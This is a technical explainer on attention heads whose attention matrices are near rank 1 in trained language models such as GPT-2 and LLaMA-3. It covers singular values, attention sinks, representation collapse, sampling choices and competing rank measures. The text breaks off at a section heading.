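# Near rank-1 attention heads in trained language models: how they are measured and whether they are redundant

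## Attention heads, singular values and the meaning of rank 1

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a text as a sequence of small pieces and predict which piece comes next. Attention heads carry information from one piece to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, and larger models can have more than a thousand. For every text, each head computes a square table of weights, called the attention matrix, which determines how much each piece draws on every other.

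In many trained models, a large share of the attention matrices have nearly identical rows, which makes them close to rank 1. This usually happens because nearly every row puts most of its weight on the first token. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) called this attention collapse in *When Attention Collapses*. They found it in the deeper layers of several GPT-2 models, and also in LLaMA-3 8B and other models with billions of parameters, and they concluded that the affected layers are redundant. Whether that follows depends partly on which matrix is close to rank 1, because a transformer contains several kinds and researchers have published results about collapse for more than one of them.

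### How a head computes its attention matrix

A tokeniser cuts the text into T tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and passes the T vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. In each layer, twelve attention heads move information between tokens, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The path that carries the old vector past a layer unchanged is a skip connection, or residual connection.

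Inside a head, three learned weight matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, of length d = 64 in GPT-2 small: a query, a key and a value. The head compares token i with token j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing it by √d. The result is a score. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole computation is

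A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

head output = AV

Softmax replaces each score s in a row by eˢ and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so the weights in each row are nonnegative and sum to 1. M is the causal mask, which is 0 where j ≤ i and minus infinity where j > i. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, token i puts no weight on later tokens. A model trained to predict the next token needs this mask because otherwise it could copy the next token from the input. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of a causal attention matrix is always (1, 0, 0, …, 0).

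Token i "attends to" token j when the entry in row i and column j of A is large. Row i of AV is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of A. A fourth weight matrix, the output matrix, maps this average back to 768 numbers, and the sum over all heads goes into the residual stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) follows earlier work in saying that the query and key weights determine where information comes from, while the value and output weights determine what information moves.

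### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has, that is, how many rows one needs in order to build all the others by scaling and adding. Three small cases:

```
B =  2   4        C =  1   0        D =  1     0
     1   2             0   1             0.9   0.1
```

B has rank 1 because its first row is twice its second. C has rank 2. D also has rank 2, since neither of its rows is a multiple of the other, but they point in almost the same direction. This report is about matrices like D, which could be the causal attention matrix of a two-token text. Exact rank does not distinguish D from C.

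The singular value decomposition does. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u's are columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, the v's likewise, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 give the size of each piece. The number of non-zero singular values is the exact rank. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, so each piece accounts for a definite share of the whole. For B the singular values are 5 and 0. For C they are 1 and 1, an even split. For D they are about 1.347 and 0.074, and the first piece accounts for 99.7 per cent of the total. D is near rank 1 in just this sense, and a near rank-1 head is one whose attention matrix looks like D: almost everything lies in a single singular direction, under whatever measure and cut-off the researcher has stated.

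### Which attention matrices can have rank 1

In a rank-1 matrix every row is a multiple of one and the same row. In an attention matrix every row also sums to 1, so the multiples must all be equal, and the rows are identical. There are two simple ways for this to happen. Either every row puts all its weight on one column, or every row spreads its weight evenly. With four tokens:

```
sink               uniform                causal average
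1  0  0  0         1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4     1    0    0    0
1  0  0  0         1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4     1/2  1/2  0    0
1  0  0  0         1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4     1/3  1/3  1/3  0
1  0  0  0         1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4     1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4
```

The sink matrix and the uniform matrix each have one non-zero singular value, 2 and 1 respectively. But the uniform matrix breaks the causal mask in its first three rows. In a GPT-style model, a head that averages equally over each token and everything before it produces the matrix on the right. That matrix has rank 4, and its largest singular direction accounts for only about 78 per cent of the total.

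The gap does not close in longer texts. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) compares attention with and without a causal mask when all scores are zero. Without the mask, the attention matrix is uniform and has rank 1 at every length. With the mask, the squared singular values add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like the logarithm of T, while the largest singular value never exceeds 2, so its square never exceeds 4. At 100 tokens the sum is about 5.19, so the largest singular value accounts for at most 4/5.19, or 77 per cent, of it.

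Sanyal and colleagues describe collapsed heads as performing "near-uniform averaging across the sequence", but the heads they measured as rank 1 must be much closer to the sink matrix. They used 100-token texts and models with a causal mask, and they required the leading singular directions to account for 90 per cent of the total. If a head averages evenly over the tokens it can reach, one direction is not enough to meet that threshold.

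The first row of a causal attention matrix is always (1, 0, …, 0), so the matrix has exact rank 1 only if every row puts all its weight on the first token. Softmax can approach this sink but never reach it, because it makes every weight on and below the diagonal positive. A triangular matrix with a positive diagonal has a positive determinant (the product of the diagonal entries), so its exact rank is T. A causal head can therefore only be near rank 1. This short proof of full rank appears in papers on quite different subjects, including *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) and, for time series, *RankFormer* (2026).

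Near rank 1 is a slightly looser condition than exact rank 1. Suppose that in a 100-token text every token from the third onwards puts all its weight on the third. The first two tokens cannot attend to the third, but their rows make up at most 2 per cent of the sum of squared entries, so the matrix still counts as near rank 1. The same reasoning does not apply when each token spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. A row that concentrates on one token contributes 1 to the sum, while a row that spreads evenly over i tokens contributes only 1/i, so the first few rows, which differ most from the rest, contribute the most.

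A token that collects attention in this way is an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses the term for a token that receives exceptionally high attention but carries little information. A content word that receives high attention because it is informative is therefore not a sink. In GPT-style models the usual sink is the first token, whatever it happens to be. BERT, an older model without a causal mask, has sinks at the markers that separate sentences. The survey cites a count in which the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. This figure doesn't give the share of heads that are near rank-1, because the largest weight in a row can still be modest.

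In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, Lee (2026) plotted the scores of one head in the fifth layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B on 256 tokens of Dickens, after subtracting each row's average. The diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, stands out with a mean of about 1.5, and the first column, where they attend to the first token, stands out with a mean of about 6.1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 4.6 means that a token gives the first token roughly a hundred times the weight it gives itself.

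### The rank of a head's weights

A head's attention matrix depends on the input text, whereas its query, key, value and output weight matrices are fixed after training. In GPT-2 small, each weight matrix is 768 by 64 (or the transpose), so its rank can be at most 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the singular values of all four matrices for all 144 heads and found rank 64 every time. That result depends on a numerical tolerance, and a few of the singular values are close to zero. They also computed the effective rank, a graded measure that falls when the singular values are very unequal. It was noticeably below 64 for some heads, especially in their output weights, though the average was fairly close to 64.

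GPT-2 small belongs to the family in which Sanyal and colleagues report collapsed attention, so full-rank weights can evidently produce attention matrices near rank 1. A head can have 64 usable dimensions in its keys and queries and still give the first token the highest score in almost every row on ordinary text.

The score matrix QKᵀ/√d is computed before the attention matrix. Lee points out that the score matrix's rank is at most the head size, 64 or so, however long the text. This bound does not apply to the attention matrix, because the softmax transforms every entry separately. In the zero-score case above, a score matrix of rank 0 yields a causal attention matrix of rank T.

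### The rank of the token representations

The third object is the table of token vectors after a given layer, which has T rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small. If its rows become alike, the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. This is usually called representation collapse, or simply "rank collapse". It gets confused with attention collapse because the best-known theorem in the area concerns representations.

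Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a transformer without skip connections or MLPs, leaving only a stack of attention layers. To measure how far the token vectors are from being identical, they subtracted the single row that best approximates all of them and took the size of the remainder, called the residual. They proved that one attention layer turns a residual of size r into one of size at most c·r³, where c depends on the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, this bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. This rapid shrinking is called "doubly exponential" convergence to rank 1. The guarantee holds only when the weights and starting residual are sufficiently small, though in their experiments the collapse also occurred well outside that range.

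The cube comes from a feedback between representations and attention. When the token vectors are nearly identical, so are their queries, and therefore the rows of the score matrix. Without a mask, the rows of the attention matrix are then nearly identical too. Such a matrix gives every token almost the same average, which makes the tokens even more alike in the next layer.

Dong and colleagues checked this on the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the token vectors in all three models converged within a few layers, both before and after training. With skip connections in place, the models did not collapse. In theory, they need not, because skip connections leave a route by which the original vectors bypass every attention layer. The same analysis shows that MLPs can slow the collapse.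 They did not visibly help in the experiment, but Dong and colleagues warn that MLPs trained alongside skip connections receive unfamiliar inputs when those connections are removed. They also tested small trained models one route at a time. Routes through a single attention layer accounted for most of the predictive power, and long routes did little better than guessing, which they took as a sign of underused capacity.

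Later theoretical work relaxed some of these assumptions. According to the review in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Wu and colleagues proved that sparse or local masks slow the collapse, and that attention with layer normalisation (a step that rescales each token's vector) can settle at any rank between 1 and the maximum.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, revisited the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues described, this time in architectures that people actually use. The main theorem is that an attention layer with a residual connection and no MLP increases the rank of almost every input token table that is short of full rank. In a test on BERT-base, the measured rank stayed at about 63.7 through all twelve layers. With the residual connections switched off, it fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6. On this account,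 residual connections alone are enough to block the collapse, and the MLP contributes non-linearity.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it is about exact rank. Almost any small disturbance raises the exact rank of a matrix, as D above illustrates, so a table of nearly identical tokens can satisfy the theorem. The measurements use a numerical threshold, which helps only a little. In a companion test, Cirrincione counted every singular value above a thousandth of the largest, and a direction of that size accounts for a millionth as much of the total as the leading one. The directions can therefore be very unequal even when there is "no collapse" in this sense.

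According to the same paper, a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and one head's contribution can't be recovered from the sum alone. In BERT-base, isolating it would take 704 further numbers per token, the outputs of the other eleven heads. To find out what a single head does, a researcher therefore has to record its attention matrix or its output before the summation.

### Why these results leave the attention matrix open

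Dong and colleagues say explicitly that they study the rank of the network's output "rather than of the attention matrix". Sanyal and colleagues nonetheless summarise the theorem as one about attention matrices. This is defensible for the stripped-down network, where the proof does involve attention matrices near rank 1, and Sanyal and colleagues add that the finding does not directly apply to standard language models. Cirrincione's analysis covers models with residual connections, but it tracks the token vectors and does not measure the rank of attention matrices.

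Neither kind of collapse implies the other. A head with a perfect sink on the first token outputs that token's value vector at all T positions. The layer therefore adds the same vector to every row of the residual stream, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. A model could have such heads throughout and still keep its representations well apart. Conversely, if all the token vectors in GPT-2 became identical, the scores in each row would be equal. With the causal mask, each row would then average over the tokens up to that position, and the resulting attention matrix is not near rank 1 at the lengths and cut-off that Sanyal and colleagues use. The feedback that the 2021 proof relies on leads to a rank-1 attention matrix only when there is no causal mask.

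Li and Yao note that theory on attention matrices has mostly treated random scores or untrained networks. They try to go further with an idealised model, but it fits trained attention poorly on stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, they report a median stable rank of 1.18 across heads, against 27.51 in the idealised model. At 1.18, the first direction holds about 85 per cent of the sum. A head that averaged evenly over earlier tokens would have a stable rank of at least 1.88 at that length.

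## Collecting attention matrices: text, length and mask

Theory does not settle how trained heads behave, so researchers have to run a model on text and record its attention matrices. Each matrix depends on the text as well as the head, so the kind of text, its length and its first token can change how many heads are found to be near rank 1. The treatment of the causal mask can also change this count.

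Sanyal and colleagues used 100 texts of 100 tokens each for every model. For the GPT-2 models, they drew the texts at random from a part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, that had been held out from training. For LLaMA-3 8B, they used C4, another web collection. They repeated the GPT-2 analysis on a third, FineWeb, and reached the same conclusion. The result therefore doesn't depend on one corpus, but all three consist mostly of ordinary web pages.

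### What 100 short texts can show

A hundred tokens is roughly 75 English words, or one paragraph, which may be too short for some heads to perform their function. A head that retrieves facts from thousands of tokens back has nothing to retrieve. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so it needs text that repeats itself. On a paragraph without repetition, it may attend mostly to the first token and look collapsed.

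If the sample has too few texts, a head that is rarely active can also look collapsed. A head that is active on 3 per cent of web texts has about a one in twenty chance of looking collapsed on every text in a sample of 100.

A head can even be useful within a text and still count as near rank 1. Suppose it puts all its weight on the first token in 90 of the 100 rows, and on a different, relevant token in each of the other ten. Each row adds 1 to the sum of the squared entries, so the first column accounts for 90 of the 100, and the head meets the 90 per cent cut-off. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer whose head switches in this way from token to token. The head attends to the preceding token at three trigger characters and to the first token at most others.

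### Running the model and storing the matrices

Most software now computes attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which are faster because they work in small blocks and never store the whole attention matrix in memory. To record the matrix, researchers have to switch to the slower standard implementation, called "eager" in Hugging Face's transformers library, and request the attention weights as an extra output.

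LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so one text produces 1,024 matrices of T² numbers each. At two bytes per number, the storage grows as follows:

| Tokens | Numbers per head | Numbers per layer | Numbers in the whole model | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 320,000 | 10 million | 20 MB |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 32 million | 1 billion | 2 GB |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 2.1 billion | 69 billion | 137 GB |

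One can save every attention matrix for a text of 100 tokens, but at 8,192 tokens it is better to reduce each matrix to a number inside its layer and discard it before the next layer runs. This keeps only about 4 GB of attention weights in memory at a time. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated their own measures inside the attention module in this way in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. LLaMA-3's heads share keys and values in groups, but every head has its own queries and therefore its own attention matrix.

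Computing time grows faster than storage. A full singular value decomposition takes time roughly proportional to T³, so a matrix at 8,192 tokens takes about 550,000 times as long as one at 100. But checking whether the first direction reaches 90 per cent requires only the largest singular value and the sum of the squared entries, which are much faster to compute.

Software that processes several texts together pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that the calculation has to ignore these tokens, since they add rows and columns to the attention matrix that are unrelated to the text. Cutting all texts to the same length makes padding unnecessary.

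### The causal mask

Standard software for GPT-style models applies the causal mask automatically. Sanyal and colleagues left it out of some of their attention maps to make them easier to read, and they note that GPT-2 computes causal attention. They don't say whether they also left it out when they computed the ranks. Their formula for the attention matrix doesn't make this clear, because it has no mask in the main text but has one in the theoretical appendix.

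Whether the mask is applied matters for heads that spread their weight evenly, which have rank 1 without the mask but miss the 90 per cent cut-off with it. The argument that collapsed heads must be sinks therefore holds only for masked matrices. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, very even attention is typical of early layers, which tend to be important. An analysis without the mask could count some of those heads as collapsed.

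Sanyal and colleagues also counted how many columns account for 90 per cent of the sum of squared entries, which narrows the uncertainty. An unmasked matrix with even weights would need 90 of its 100 columns. In many deep layers of the GPT-2 models the average was close to one, so most heads there must be sinks with or without the mask. They report no such count for LLaMA-3 8B, so if they left the mask out, the roughly 500 heads they found near rank 1 in that model could include some that spread their weight evenly.

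### The first token

Many tokenisers place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text, but sinks do not require one. Guo and colleagues found that in OLMo, an open model trained without such a token, the first token of the text usually becomes a sink. When they shuffled the words of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", many heads in layer 24 still divided their attention between the first token, now an arbitrary word, and the first full stop.

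A model trained with the special token should also be measured with it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such models performed much worse without it.

The sink's position can vary between models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plotted heads from the last eight layers of five models on one multiple-choice question about Python. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B used the first token as the sink, while Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B divided the weight between two tokens. A sink score, the average weight on the first token, misses a sink on the second token, but the rank is the same whichever column collects the weight.

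When a head has two sinks, whether it counts as near rank 1 can depend on where the second one falls. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token until the first full stop, then divides it equally between that token and the full stop. In a 100-token text with the first full stop at token 5, the leading singular direction accounts for 96 per cent of the total, so the head is near rank 1. If the first full stop is at token 51 instead, the share falls to 87 per cent, which is below the cut-off, although the head follows the same rule in both texts.

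### Dependence on the kind of text

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on one kind of text, meaning that nearly all its attention weight goes to sinks, and active on another. They plotted the attention of head 25 in layer 16 (both numbered from 0) on three random samples from Wikipedia and three of code from GitHub. The head was dormant on Wikipedia but attended to other tokens on code. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's next-token prediction loss rose markedly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

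Head 25 would probably count as collapsed if its rank were measured on Wikipedia text, but not if it were measured on code. Head 28 in the same layer is more dormant on code. Head 20 is dormant on some texts and active on others, with no visible difference between the two sources. Guo and colleagues write that many heads depend on context in this way, but they show only these three and give no count. They featured head 25 because its behaviour was easy to interpret.

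Averaging over texts can hide or exaggerate a head whose rank depends on the kind of text. Sanyal and colleagues average each head's approximate rank, the number of singular directions needed to reach 90 per cent, over all 100 texts. A head with rank 1 on prose and rank 9 on code would average 1.4 if 5 per cent of the texts were code, and 5 if half were.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared three benchmarks on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, PIQA tests common sense about the physical world, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. To flag 15 per cent of the model's heads, they set the sink score threshold at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on PIQA and 0.109 on WinoGrande. On MMLU the flagged heads were mostly in later layers and made up over 60 per cent of layer 23, whereas on PIQA they made up over half of layer 3.

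Some of this difference may come from length. In their main tests, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included five worked examples with each MMLU question, which brought the prompt to about 3,000 tokens. They also included five with WinoGrande, whose items are much shorter, and none with PIQA. If they did the same here, the threshold falls as the prompts get longer. A threshold of 0.077 is very low. A head can pass it with 92 per cent of its weight on tokens other than the first, so many of the heads flagged on MMLU may be far from first-token sinks.

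When the same comparison used the size of a head's output relative to the average in its layer, the thresholds stayed between 0.435 and 0.473, and the flagged heads were in similar layers on all three benchmarks. In this model, relative output size was thus more stable across benchmarks than attention to the first token.

Sok and colleagues also report more stability in attention patterns. In attention maps from Google's Gemma-3-4B, individual heads seemed to keep their patterns as the input changed. But the maps they show come from MMLU, where the questions share a format, and they say the observation needs more rigorous testing. It is therefore weak evidence that a head keeps its pattern when the text switches from prose to code.

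### Dependence on length

Sok and colleagues also measured sink scores on inputs of different lengths. The scores fell as the inputs got longer, but more slowly for heads with an average score of at least 0.6, and most slowly for those at 0.8 or more. The most stable heads were mainly in deep layers.

They attribute the fall to softmax. Each row sums to 1, so the average weight per token shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't show that the first token in particular must lose weight, since a perfect sink has a score of 1 at any length. More depends on how strongly a head favours the first token. Suppose that in every row the first token gets u times the weight of each other available token. Row i then gives it u/(u + i − 1), and averaging over the rows gives these sink scores:

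| u | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The weak sink fades quickly and the strong one slowly, which matches what Sok and colleagues observed.

However, a lower sink score does not always mean a higher rank. For the weak sink in the table, the first column still accounts for about 97 per cent of the sum of squared entries at 8,192 tokens, because the remaining weight is spread so thinly over thousands of tokens that its squares add almost nothing. If each row's remaining weight were instead on a single relevant token, a different one for each row, the rank would rise sharply. Sink scores therefore can't replace measuring rank directly on long texts.

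Li and Yao's results for GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens give some indication of what such a measurement would find. The median share of the total in the first direction was about 85 per cent, so at most half of the heads they measured would meet the 90 per cent cut-off.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked attention heads in the chat version of OLMo-2-7B over three educational web texts of at least 512 tokens each. As each text grew, fewer heads exceeded a fixed threshold on the sink score. The measure based on output size fluctuated while the text was short, then settled. In Qwen2.5-7B, a few heads put more than 0.8 of their attention weight on the first token for web texts of up to 3,000 tokens, but essentially none did for the long MMLU prompts. The researchers suggest length as one explanation, but the content also differed. In the plots by Sok and colleagues, each point is a separate input,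 so length and content vary together there too.

The causal mask makes it possible to separate length from content. A token's attention weights don't depend on later tokens, so the matrix for the first 100 tokens of a text is the top-left 100 by 100 block of the matrix for the whole text. A single run at 8,192 tokens therefore contains the matrices for every shorter prefix of the text.

### A sampling protocol

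The following procedure takes these problems into account:

1. Collect several kinds of text and keep them separate: web prose, code, conversation, passages that repeat themselves, and long documents with a question about something near the beginning. Use at least 100 texts of each kind. To support a claim that a head is almost never active, use 300, since a head that is active on 1 per cent of texts has only about a one in twenty chance of looking collapsed on all of them.
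2. Start each text at the beginning of a document. Add the beginning-of-sequence token if the model had one in training, and record the choice.
3. Cut the texts within each kind to the same length, as long as the model and the memory allow. Run the model with its causal mask, and take the top-left blocks at 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens and so on.
4. Check a few matrices before going further. Every row should sum to 1, every entry above the diagonal should be 0, and the first row should be (1, 0, …, 0). A missing mask or stray padding will usually show up here.
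5. Inside each layer, compute the rank measure and note which column holds the most weight. Then discard the matrix.
6. Save the result for every head, text and length. For each kind of text and each length, report the share of texts on which the head is near rank 1 alongside its average rank, so that a head like number 25 in layer 16 remains visible.

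## Measuring the rank of one attention matrix

Researchers use several measures to summarise an attention matrix, and they can give very different results. For example, the same matrix can have an approximate rank of 1 and an effective rank of 55. Some measures use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, while others use the columns of the matrix directly.

### Approximate rank, stable rank and effective rank

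Sanyal and colleagues use the approximate rank k*, which is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ

They set τ to 0.90. Because k* is a whole number, it doesn't show how close a matrix is to the cut-off. A matrix with 90.1 per cent in its first direction and one with 99.9 per cent both have k* = 1.

The stable rank is continuous:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 divided by the first direction's share, so a stable rank of 1.25 means a share of 80 per cent. A head has k* = 1 at τ = 0.90 exactly when its stable rank is at most 1/0.90, or about 1.11. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses stable rank instead of exact rank for the queries, keys and values of Llama 70B, because small perturbations and numerical noise barely change it. But the stable rank doesn't depend on how the remainder is distributed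 among the other directions, so a value of 2 can mean two equal directions, or one large direction and a hundred small ones.

The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, does depend on that distribution. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

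The effective rank never exceeds the exact rank, and it equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Li and Yao also define a version that uses σᵢ² in place of σᵢ, which gives small singular values much less influence.

These measures can give very different results for the same matrix. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 0.3. The squared values add up to 100 + 99 × 0.09 = 108.91, and the first direction accounts for 91.8 per cent of the total. The unsquared values add up to 10 + 99 × 0.3 = 39.7, and the first direction accounts for 25 per cent.

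| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Approximate rank k*, τ = 0.90 | 1 |
| Approximate rank k*, τ = 0.95 | 40 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1.9 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values | 55 |
| Exact rank | 100 |

These singular values are too large for a 100-token attention matrix. Each row adds at most 1 to the sum of their squares, so the sum can't exceed 100. Shrinking all the values by 5 per cent would fix this without changing any result in the table, because every measure there depends only on the ratios between the singular values.

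Papers define "effective rank" differently, so the definition needs checking in each one. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) uses the term for the number of components that reach a stated share of the variance, such as 90 per cent. This is the same measure as k*, but the paper applies it to matrices other than the attention matrix. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) uses the term for the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. For the invented spectrum, this count is 100 if the fraction is 1 per cent and 1 if it is 10 per cent.

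### The same split in GPT-2

Real attention matrices show a similar gap between stable rank and effective rank. Li and Yao ran GPT-2 on 12 documents from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed every singular value for all 144 heads. At 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank was 1.18, while the median effective rank, computed from plain singular values, was 314.

A very simple head can produce such a gap. Suppose that at 1,024 tokens every token puts 95 per cent of its weight on the first token and 5 per cent on itself. The largest singular value is about 30.4 and nearly all the others are 0.05, so the stable rank is 1.003. But the small values add up to about 51, more than the largest, so the effective rank is about 150. If each token puts 10 per cent on itself instead of 5, the effective rank rises to about 377, but the stable rank is only 1.01. A high effective rank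 therefore doesn't show that a head is doing anything complicated.

A low stable rank also doesn't show that the small directions are useless. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) reports that when the attention in a trained softmax model was cut to a fixed rank at inference, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.6 at rank 33 and 49.7 at rank 3. The small directions evidently mattered to that model as a whole. But the truncation wasn't limited to heads that were already near rank 1, so it doesn't show how much the small directions matter in those heads. Training a model under a rank limit from the start recovered most of the lost performance.

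Stable rank also varies widely between GPT-2's heads, which the medians don't show. Li and Yao took each head's median stable rank over the 12 documents and found that, in a typical layer, the highest was 4.2 times the lowest. A substantial minority of heads could therefore be far from rank 1 even though the pooled median is 1.18.

### How much depends on the cut-off

Sanyal and colleagues tested their choice of τ by trying values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. For each layer, they plotted the highest mean k* among its heads. This maximum hardly changed across the four values in the layers they had classed as collapsed.

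This is good evidence that the finding of collapsed layers in those two models doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. If every head in a layer still has k* = 1 at τ = 0.95, each has at least 95 per cent of its sum of squares in one direction. But the test covers only layers in which all heads are collapsed, so it doesn't show how many individual heads elsewhere would change category. It also doesn't cover LLaMA-3 8B, where the main finding is a count of individual heads.

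Such a count can be more sensitive to τ. For a matrix to have k* = 1, its stable rank can be at most 1.25, 1.18, 1.11 or 1.05 for the four values of τ. In Li and Yao's measurements, the median stable rank before rounding is 1.182, slightly above the limit of 1.176 for τ = 0.85. At least half of their GPT-2 matrices would therefore have k* = 1 at τ = 0.80, and at most half at τ = 0.85. These matrices are ten times as long as those in the test by Sanyal and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. Reporting the distribution of stable ranks alongside any count of near rank-1 heads would let readers apply a different cut-off.

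### Column mass and sink score

The singular values show that a matrix has one dominant direction, but not which token is responsible. Sanyal and colleagues therefore also compute the share of the sum of squares in each column:

mass of column j = (sum of squared entries in column j) / (sum of all squared entries)

The number m* is the smallest number of columns whose masses add up to at least 90 per cent of the total. If m* is 1, a single token's column holds at least 90 per cent of the sum of the squared attention weights.

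Column mass is the stricter test, because the first singular direction always accounts for at least as much of the sum of squares as any one column. A matrix with m* = 1 therefore also has k* = 1 at the same cut-off, but a matrix with k* = 1 can have a larger m*. For example, if every row splits its weight equally between the same two tokens, the rows are identical and the rank is 1, but m* is 2.

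The sink score is simpler still, since it only averages the first column:

sink score = (A₁₁ + A₂₁ + … + A_T1) / T

Because A₁₁ is always 1, the score lies between 1/T and 1. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if its score exceeds 0.3. They say there is no principled way to find the best threshold, but they chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and not very sensitive to text length. They recommend comparing heads at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the same threshold to Mamba, which has no softmax attention but whose layers can be rewritten in terms of a hidden attention matrix.

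A sink score above 0.3 is a much weaker condition than being near rank 1. Gu and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA-3 8B exceeded that score, whereas Sanyal and colleagues counted about half of the model's heads as near rank 1. The two studies used different texts, but the difference in measures alone could produce a gap this large. For example, if a head puts 35 per cent of its weight on the first token and 65 per cent on one other token that changes from row to row, it passes the 0.3 threshold, but the first column of its attention matrix contributes only about 22 per cent of the sum of its squared weights.

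Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest another measure based on attention weights, the average entropy of the rows. The entropy is low when each token attends to only a few others, so this measure also detects heads with several sinks. But it is a poor measure of rank. If every token attends only to the one before it, each row has zero entropy, but the rows are nearly all different and the matrix has almost full rank.

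### When a sink head counts as near rank 1

Sanyal and colleagues don't say how much weight the first token must receive before a head has k* = 1, but we can derive this threshold from the definitions.

Suppose that every row puts weight s on the first token and spreads the remaining 1 − s evenly over n other tokens, which differ from row to row. The first token adds s² to the row's sum of squares. Each of the n others adds ((1 − s)/n)², so together they add (1 − s)²/n. The first column's share of the total is therefore

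s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/n)

Setting this to at least 0.90 and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) ≥ 3/√n

The first singular direction's share is at least as large as the first column's, so this condition guarantees that k* = 1. The condition is also close to the exact threshold when n is small compared with the text length and the other attended tokens vary between rows. The calculation ignores the first few rows, which have fewer than n other tokens to attend to.

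For other cut-offs, √(τ/(1 − τ)) replaces the 3. The minimum weight on the first token is then:

| Other tokens per row (n) | τ = 0.80 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

At the usual cut-off, a head can put a quarter of its weight on one relevant token in every row and still count as near rank 1. If it divides its attention among nine relevant tokens, it can give them half its weight between them. This is because the measure uses a sum of squares, to which weight spread over many tokens adds very little. A near rank-1 head may therefore give the first token well under 90 per cent of its attention.

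Sanyal and colleagues prove that if every row puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the same token, the attention matrix differs from a perfect sink by at most ε√(2T) in Frobenius norm. With the 90 per cent cut-off, this bound guarantees k* = 1 when that weight is at least about 82 per cent. The derivation above gives a lower threshold, 75 per cent for n = 1, because it compares the matrix with its own first column rather than with a column of ones.

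### Are collapsed heads averaging evenly?

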